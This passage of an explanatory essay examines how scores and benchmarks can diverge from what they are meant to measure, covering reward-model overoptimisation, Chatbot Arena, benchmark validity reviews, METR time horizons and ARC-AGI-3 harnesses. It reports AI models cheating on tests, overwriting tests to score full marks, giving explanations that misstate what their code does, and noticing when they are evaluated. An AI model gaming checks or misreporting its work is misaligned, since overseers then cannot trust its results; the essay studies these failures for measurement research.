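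Khalaf and colleagues call the fall in true quality inevitable in their paper's summary, but their theorem is weaker. It shows that, for best-of-*n* and several related methods, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. A developer who measures true quality on a sample and finds a peak therefore knows that stronger selection won't lead to a better one.

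Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have made *M* comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed *K*, the best possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Weak selection limits the gain when *K* is small, but when *K* is large the limit is the shortage of comparisons, and selecting harder cannot help. More data helps slowly, because √(log *M*) rises by only 40 per cent as the number of comparisons *M* grows from 600 to 300,000. In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, √(log *M*) explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted about equally well. The researchers did not test the rule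 with human judgements or by training a language model on the scores.

Developers often choose between reward models by checking how accurately each predicts preferences on a fixed test set. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this can pick the wrong one. Their reward models were judges that compared two short stories and gave a verdict in words. Those that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, those that gave only a verdict produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight comparisons. In five of the seven, the lead was too large to be explained by chance in the rating matches.

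The same thing happened with different versions of a single judge. A version that agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of the test pairs trained a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent. The test set contained stories by people, whereas during the writer's training the judge compared the writer's own stories, which were changing in response to its verdicts.

The gold model may have favoured one side, since it also gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the stories, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, just over half. High ratings also hid an obvious fault that a judge comparing two stories at a time cannot detect. In one of the experiments, 94 per cent of the stories by a highly rated writer opened with the same line.

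### The best of many scores on Chatbot Arena

Companies also use human approval to compare finished models in public. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates a score for each model from these votes, using the same kind of formula that relates a reward model's scores to people's choices. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the votes between the two.

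Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

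Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. If a company tests several equally good versions and publishes the highest score, it publishes the luckiest one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary.

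Those margins correspond to a standard error of roughly 10 points. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2 standard errors above their mean, so a company that tested 27 identical copies and published the highest score could expect it to be about 20 points too high.

Real versions differ in quality, and choosing a better one is a legitimate reason to test them. The shrinkage formula can separate real differences from luck. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has one of 10. The fraction of a version's lead that is real, on average, is then 225 / (225 + 100), or about 0.69. The best of 27 would score about 36 points above the average version, with 25 of those points real and 11 due to luck. In a second trial, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them,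 but one pair is not enough to tell how much of that gap was real.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this does not address the main problem, since a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. The operators answered the charge of favouritism by saying that they try to meet every company's request for testing, as far as they have capacity, according to The Decoder.

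LMArena's fuller reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, said that the simulated figures had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena, now called Arena, put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is plausible, since the standard error after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

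The operators add that the effect soon disappears as visitors cast new votes on the released model. They are right, because the new votes were not used to choose the model. If the 3,000 test votes still count and 27,000 new ones join them, an error of 11 points falls to about 1. The inflated score matters most just after a release, when there are few new votes. On a crowded leaderboard, 11 points can move a model several places.

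The two sides also disagreed about how much open models feature on the site. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent and gave 40.9 per cent instead. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from those whose makers publish only the parameters. They estimated the two groups' shares of the site's data at 8.9 and 29.7 per cent, which add up to 38.6 per cent.

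New votes remove the luck from a score, but they cannot correct a difference between what visitors vote for and what a user needs. A company that tests many versions will tend to release the one that voters like best, for whatever reason. Companies can also train on the requests and votes they collect from the site. To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The models improved little on other tasks.

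## What the cases share and how common the error is

In all six cases, someone wanted a result that was hard to score and used an easily computed number instead. The table gives one leading example from each.

| Example | Measure | Intended outcome | Source of the gap | Who noticed, and how | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krčah's jumping creatures | Height of the centre of gravity, later of the block that started lowest | Jumping | Tall bodies scored well by standing still or somersaulting | Krčah, who watched the somersaults | No, the second measure rewarded somersaults |
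| GenProg | Tests passed | A correct program | Tests missed deleted features, and the testing software had faults | Other researchers, who reran the published patches | Partly: better tests rejected the wrong patches but did not produce correct ones |
| SWE-bench Verified | Share of tasks whose hidden tests a patch passes | Fixing real software issues | Weak tests, unfair tests and memorised answers | OpenAI and outside researchers, through audits, extra tests and a review by maintainers | No, the recommended successor had similar faults |
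| The AI CUDA Engineer | Speedup over PyTorch | Fast, correct GPU kernels | A fault in the evaluation code, and wasteful PyTorch code | Outsiders, who ran the kernels | Partly: the revised speedups were more believable, but new exploits kept appearing on KernelBench |
| Software for choosing patients | Predicted cost of care | Need for care | Lower spending on Black patients | Researchers who had both the scores and the medical records | Mostly, in a trial on the maker's own data |
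| The GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Helpful answers | Users can reward flattery | OpenAI, within days of the release | Unclear: OpenAI withdrew the update and promised new tests |

### Where the gaps came from

Some of these measures were wrong from the start. Even a perfect prediction of medical costs would have understated Black patients' need for care. Krčah's first measure would have counted a motionless tower's height toward its score even in an experiment without evolution.

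Other measures worked well until the candidates being scored changed. The geologists' criterion failed once an algorithm proposed the underground layouts, tests that worked for programmers' patches were a poor guide to random ones, and the answers picked by small reward models got worse as researchers selected more strongly. The gap *B* was small for the candidates people would normally propose but large for a few others, and a search for the highest score tends to find those few.

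Sometimes the measure was reasonable but the software failed to compute it. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. One aim was to keep the forces on the aircraft and pilot low. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Feldt could correct the arithmetic and keep the same criteria for a good landing.

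One experiment can have several of these problems at once. Of the 55 bugs that GenProg's developers reported as repaired, 53 had no correct patch. Faulty testing software accounts for 37 of these, and weak tests for the other 16. Correcting only the software would have removed most of the error but still given a count of 18 repairs instead of 2.

Krčah and OpenAI discovered their own problems, but outsiders found the problems in GenProg, the AI CUDA Engineer and the health-care software. They could because GenProg's developers had published their patches, Sakana had released its kernels, and a hospital had given researchers its records. In every row of the table, somebody could examine the outcome separately from the score. When nobody can, the error stays hidden, so the table cannot show how often experimenters overestimate what their metrics measure or how long they usually take to find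 out.

### Anecdotes without a denominator

Lehman and colleagues write that experimenters "often overestimate" how accurately a measure reflects success. They also write that digital evolution probably surprises experimenters most often when they select for something other than what they intended.

They collected their evidence by asking for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. From 90 submissions they chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Not all of the 32 involve a bad measure. Five entries, some containing several stories, are classed as misspecified fitness functions. The rest describe faults in simulators or hardware, similarities to living things, and results better than the experimenters expected. For example, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots that reached a light by spinning instead of steering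 towards it. The spinning robots coped better with high speeds and differences in hardware, and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

We can't turn such stories into a rate without knowing how many experiments the researchers had run. Ninety stories would mean one in every ten experiments if the people who replied had run 900 between them, but one in a thousand if they had run 90,000. Researchers with nothing odd to report also had little reason to reply, which makes surprises look more common than they are. On the other hand, Lehman and colleagues think that researchers have probably forgotten other stories, and experimenters who look only at the score don't notice surprises they could report.

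They suggest surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised. This would supply the missing denominator, but it would count surprises rather than errors, and errors can go unnoticed. Schoenauer's team would have had no surprise to report if no expert had looked at their underground layouts.

The collection is good evidence that competent people make this mistake in many kinds of experiment. The contributors also know about the failed attempts that published papers leave out, so their opinion that the mistake is common deserves some weight, but the 32 stories cannot confirm it.

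### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues covers a defined set of papers, so its findings can be expressed as rates. The researchers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Experts read those and kept 445. To check the screening, the researchers sorted 50 of the papers by hand and found that the model had wrongly rejected one of the nine relevant ones.

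The 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. For a random sample of 46 papers, two experts answered the questions independently. The table gives the main results and how often the two experts agreed.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | How often two reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 54% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 49% | 0.317 |
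| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% | 0.305 |
| The paper compares models with people | 32.4% | 80% | 0.610 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | – | – |
| The paper's claims stay within the scope of its definition | 96.0% | 93% | 0.854 |

Kappa corrects the rate of agreement for luck. If reviewers agree on a share *p* of the papers and each question has *k* possible answers, then

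κ = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Agreement was much weaker on three of the results people are most likely to quote.

Agreement was weakest on whether a paper defines what its benchmark measures. The reviewers agreed only 54 per cent of the time, less than the roughly 66 per cent expected if each had said yes to 78 per cent of papers at random. If the sample is typical, both reviewers would find a definition in about 55 per cent of papers, and at least one would in almost all of them. The figure of 78.2 per cent lies between these strict and generous readings of the question. The sample had only 46 papers, so these estimates are rough too.

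The figure for contested definitions is also inconsistent. In the main text, Bean and colleagues give 47.8 per cent as contested and 52.2 per cent as widely agreed. Their appendix counts 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, which would make the contested share about 53 per cent. Either way, roughly half of the benchmarks measure something that experts define in different ways, such as harmlessness.

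Nearly half of the papers offer no evidence that their benchmark measures what it should. Those benchmarks may still be valid, but readers have less reason to trust them. Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They find no analysis of the errors models make and recommend adding unpublished questions, but still judge it generally valid for mathematics at that level. They are more doubtful that its scores measure logical reasoning.

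A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty after a paper has offered evidence for it. The reviewers counted real-world tasks as one kind of evidence. SWE-bench meets that standard because its tasks come from real software projects, but some of its tests accept wrong patches and others reject correct ones.

The low figure for statistics mostly concerns a different problem, because error bars describe the noise *e* and not the consistent gap *B*.

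Of the review's questions, the one about the scope of claims gives the closest thing to a count of experimenters who overestimate their measures. Reviewers agreed well on this question, and found that claims went beyond the paper's own definition in only 18 cases and stayed within it in 435. This is evidence that most researchers who build benchmarks do not exaggerate openly. But a researcher can define reasoning broadly, test it with a narrow set of puzzles, and make claims that fit the definition but go beyond what the puzzles test. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so the researchers who built the rest had to assume that their tasks represented something wider.

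The 18 cases also leave out people who misread a benchmark after its publication, such as a manager who takes a score for fixing Python bugs as a measure of general programming skill. The review covers papers from academic conferences, so it can miss benchmarks that companies release on their own. It shows that many benchmark papers give readers too little information to tell whether a score measures what it should, but it does not show how often the error occurs.

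### Treating the measure as the goal

Psychological experiments can test whether people lose sight of what a measure stands for. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the word *surrogation* for acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may survey them. A manager surrogates by making decisions as if a higher score were the same as happier customers.

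Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, the idea that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might report the survey score instead. In two experiments, the researchers varied how pay depended on measures of a company's strategy. As predicted, surrogation was strongest when pay depended on a single measure, and weaker when it depended on several measures of the same goal.

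Pay makes such results harder to interpret, because a manager with a bonus for high survey scores has a reason to raise them even while knowing that the survey is imperfect. A later study, *Surrogation*, helps to separate this incentive from confusion. It found that managers surrogated (treated the measure as the goal) when they were merely given a measure, with no pay attached. It also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

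In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that people surrogated less when they helped select a company's strategy. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) reports that discussing the strategy without helping to select it may not be enough to reduce surrogation.

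Akinyele also ran a new experiment, with 80 online workers standing in for managers. They read a short business case and made decisions about it. Some received fixed pay and others performance-based pay, and the case described a company culture based on either control or flexibility. As in the 2012 study, people paid for performance surrogated significantly more. Company culture made no significant difference.

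This supports the earlier finding on pay, but it is a small study. If 40 people were in each pay group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.63

standard deviations, which is fairly large. It could easily have missed a smaller effect of company culture. Small studies that do find a significant effect also tend to overstate its size, because a small effect reaches significance only with the help of luck. *Replication in experimental management accounting research* (2021), a journal editorial, gives a similar warning about the whole field. It says that small samples and flexible ways of collecting data cast doubt on the conclusions of early experiments, and notes that large projects had failed to repeat central findings in social psychology and behavioural economics.

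These experiments make it more plausible that scientists confuse measures with outcomes, because people seem to do so even without a bonus or bad faith. But the participants were playing the role of managers, so the results don't show how often scientists make the error. Scientists usually choose their own goals, which may partly protect them. A company that picks a coding model by its score on someone else's benchmark has less of that protection.

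### What simple measures have achieved

Even so, simple measures have driven a great deal of progress, and some searches would be impossible without them. In a typical run, Sims's algorithm produced about 240 new creatures per generation, or 24,000 over 100 generations. Watching each one for its ten simulated seconds would have taken a person about 67 hours, and Sims did many runs. Speed was a crude measure, but once Sims had repaired it, it led to creatures that really could move along the ground.

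Peter Bentley's work on furniture in the 1990s is another success. Professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table, and asked how he would write a meaningful fitness function for one. Lehman and colleagues report that he rewarded a few simple properties, such as having a flat top, staying upright under a load, and being light enough to carry. Several working designs evolved, including a classic four-legged table and one with a small, heavy base. Someone built one of the tables, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades.

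Much of the progress measured on faulty benchmarks also remains after correcting for their faults. Even if maintainers would merge only half of the patches that pass the tests, the improvement on SWE-bench and its successors since Claude 2 would still be very large.

A measure can therefore help experimenters find good candidates even if it inflates their scores. When *V* and *B* vary equally and independently, on average only half of a high scorer's lead is real, but choosing that candidate is still a good decision.

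Past progress is evidence that higher scores on a measure have so far gone with real improvement. It does not show that the scores capture how large the improvement is, or that the next increase will bring as much improvement as the last. In the reward-model experiments, the later increases in score came with worse answers.

The successes also can't show how often simple measures work, because we don't know how many were tried. People remember the simple measures that worked and the funniest failures, but forget the ones that produced nothing notable. The convincing evidence for Bentley's table was nearly two decades of use, which his fitness functions did not measure.

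## Testing what a score measures

Few experimenters can use a design for two decades before deciding whether its score was right, but they can test the measure before relying on it. They can apply it to cases where they already know the answer, or check whether its results stay the same when they change something that shouldn't matter.

### Scoring something that should fail

A benchmark's developer can begin by scoring a program that clearly lacks the ability being tested, such as one that sends empty replies, picks answers at random or always gives the same answer. Its score, produced by the same software that scores the real candidates, is the floor, the number of points available without the ability. Kali, which only deletes code, provided a floor for program repair. A model that answers medical questions without the images provides one for tests of image reading.

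An agent can score surprisingly well without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. In tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or orders in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, if a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, and the scoring software passes it if the database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks.

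If the GPT-4o agent had refused every impossible request, it would have scored at least 38 per cent, so it must have made some changes that the airline's rules forbade. Refusing is part of the job, so it would be unfair to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. But the score does mix two abilities:

*S* = *uR* + (1 − *u*)*C*

Here *u* is the share of requests that are impossible, *R* is the share of those that the agent refuses, and *C* is the share of possible requests that it carries out correctly. Of 100 airline tasks, 38 are impossible. An agent that refuses 30 of these and completes 5 of the other 62 scores 35 per cent, and so does an agent that refuses 10 and completes 25. The second agent completes five times as many possible requests, but an airline would learn this only if the developer reported *R* and *C* separately.

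Zhu and colleagues then compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. One part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The do-nothing agent exposed a lack of task validity in tau-bench. Another part covers *outcome validity*, which means that a pass shows the agent completed the task, and which SWE-bench lacks where its tests are weak. A third part covers how developers report their results.

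When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. The developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in their design. In KernelBench, the tests varied the numbers given to a GPU kernel but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which raised the share of kernels counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. In the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100 per cent without completing any task. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that an agent that solved no tasks scored near the top on most of eight agent benchmarks.

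The checklist also recommends the opposite test: running a program that already has the solutions and should get full marks. This can find tasks that nobody can pass. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed. As a result, one leading agent's score in that section was 28 points too low.

A low floor rules out only the tricks that the baseline program uses. In tau-bench, some tasks accept any reply that contains the right text from the database, so an agent can pass them by printing the whole database. The do-nothing agent could not have revealed this fault. A high floor shows that an agent could have earned its score without the ability, but not that any particular agent did.

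### Inspecting the highest scorers

The next check is to open the highest-scoring results and see what the candidates did. The checklist also suggests looking for odd patterns across tasks. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues used this approach on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known security flaws. In trial runs, the agents consistently passed one kind of attack, which suggested a fault in the benchmark. The developers found that the agents could reach the target server directly through the test network, without attacking the website. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10 per cent.

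Exploits often produce extreme scores, so the top of the list is a better place to look for them than a random sample. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 successful runs used an exploit. An inspector who reads 30 runs chosen at random will miss all 20 with a probability of about

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 per cent

If 20 of 1,000 runs use an exploit that puts them at the top of the ranking, an inspector who reads the 30 highest-scoring runs will see all 20. But 20 out of 30 would suggest a rate of 67 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. To estimate the rate, the inspector needs a random sample too.

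It is important to read the work itself, not just the candidate's description of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt agents to cheat. The model cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. At first peralice thought the automatic grader had marked even these few runs as cheating by mistake, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

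What an inspection finds also depends on who does it, as Schoenauer's team learned when a specialist looked at its underground layouts. Some faults do not appear in any single result. For example, nobody could have found the bias in the health-care scores by reading one patient's file.

### Comparing with other measures

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing a measure by its correlations with other measures. For *convergent* evidence, scores on two tests of the same quality should correlate even if the tests use different methods. For *discriminant* evidence, scores on tests of different qualities should correlate less, even if the tests use the same method. To check both, a researcher needs at least two qualities and at least two ways of measuring each.

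Suppose a researcher gives many language models a multiple-choice test and a written test in each of two subjects, mathematics and history. The table shows two invented sets of correlations between these tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

| Tests compared | If scores reflect the subject | If scores mostly reflect the format |
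|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: multiple choice and written | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| History: multiple choice and written | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Multiple choice: mathematics and history | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Written: mathematics and history | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics and written history | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Written mathematics and multiple-choice history | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Suppose a researcher tests models on multiple-choice mathematics, written mathematics and multiple-choice history. If the two mathematics scores agree with each other much better than either agrees with the history score, that is some evidence that they measure mathematical skill. If the multiple-choice mathematics score predicts the history score better than it predicts the written mathematics score, the researcher should suspect that the test mainly measures skill at multiple-choice questions. Even a correlation of 0.75 between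 two benchmarks may come from a shared feature such as question format, so the researcher should check for one before treating the correlation as good evidence for both.

Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared the new benchmark with others that measure something similar.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied these ideas to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Scores on two sets that involve recalling the properties of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, while scores on a set about sports and a set about liars had a correlation of only 0.11. The average over all pairs was 0.64. Models that did well on one set therefore tended to do well on most others, which makes it hard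 to argue that any single set measures a separate ability.

One reason is that larger models do better at almost everything. When Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Psychologists look for the abilities behind such correlations with a *latent factor model*:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a language model's scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities, *L* says how strongly each ability affects each score, and *e* covers errors specific to each test. Kearns also allowed the hidden abilities to depend on the number of parameters, and the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, since no score can rise above 100 per cent and even a poor model gets some answers right by guessing.

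The ordinary model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the variation the tests shared. Kearns's version produced three factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. These roughly matched simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and problems with many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the shape of the curve seems to have made most of the difference.

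Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 sets. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one set accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in average error. The thesis shows how to look for abilities behind benchmark scores, but provides little evidence that this model finds them better than earlier models do.

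Correlations cannot show whether scores are too high or too low. If every model's score were 20 points too high, the correlations would stay the same. Two benchmarks can also correlate because they share a fault, such as questions that have leaked into the models' training data.

### Time horizons and the treatment of cheating

Most scores depend on rules that a reasonable person could have set differently. An experimenter can recompute the score under each defensible rule and see whether the conclusion still holds.

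METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task that an AI system completes half of the time. METR gives people a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half. With *b* = 1, a system with a horizon of 10 hours would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours and 20 per cent of those that take 40 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon refers to how long people need, not how long the AI runs.

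METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

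| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates are so far apart because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if those four attempts are excluded. The horizon is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule, longer under the second and equal to it under the third.

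All three rules have a justification. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any means. Excluding cheating attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

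The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of both. METR called none of the figures robust. It instead concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI could review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

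METR's curve assumes that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

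METR also bases each task's human time only on the people who finished it. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect how quickly they double. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

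Rescoring a benchmark cannot reveal what its tasks leave out. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new tasks include designing an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. A benchmark built from tasks that a computer can mark would tend to overstate the length of task models can handle, because much real work has no clear point at which a computer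 can tell that it is finished.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The score can also change with the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a model scores lower if it takes more actions to find the solution.

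ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The average human tester scores about 48 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), although ARC Prize says that people can solve every game.

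OpenAI became interested in the benchmark because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. When its researchers read the records of the games, they found that ARC Prize's *harness*, or scaffold, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. The researchers changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

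OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the newer model's results with two harnesses, on games that are not fully public. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness.

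According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Someone choosing between companies' models needs the Standard score, but someone who already uses OpenAI's software may learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

The mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. On the same harness, Astra led by 55 points, not 92. That still supports the conclusion that Astra is much better at these games, but the claim that it solves nearly all of them depends on the harness.

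With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline excludes people who gave up, much as METR's human times do, so it probably overstates how well the public played. With both harnesses, the games have the same fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

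A company that tries several scoring rules can publish only the most flattering result, as some companies did with versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. It is safer to choose the main rule before seeing any scores and then publish the results under every rule.

### Comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in use

Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating when they received the numbers he used in his test. Language models can also behave differently in a test, because they can often tell from the details of a task that it is artificial. Researchers measure how often models notice this by counting the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. To find out whether noticing changes a model's behaviour, they can tell the model that it is in a test and see whether it acts differently, or compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar cases from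 real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measures whether a model respects warnings it encounters during a task. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use.

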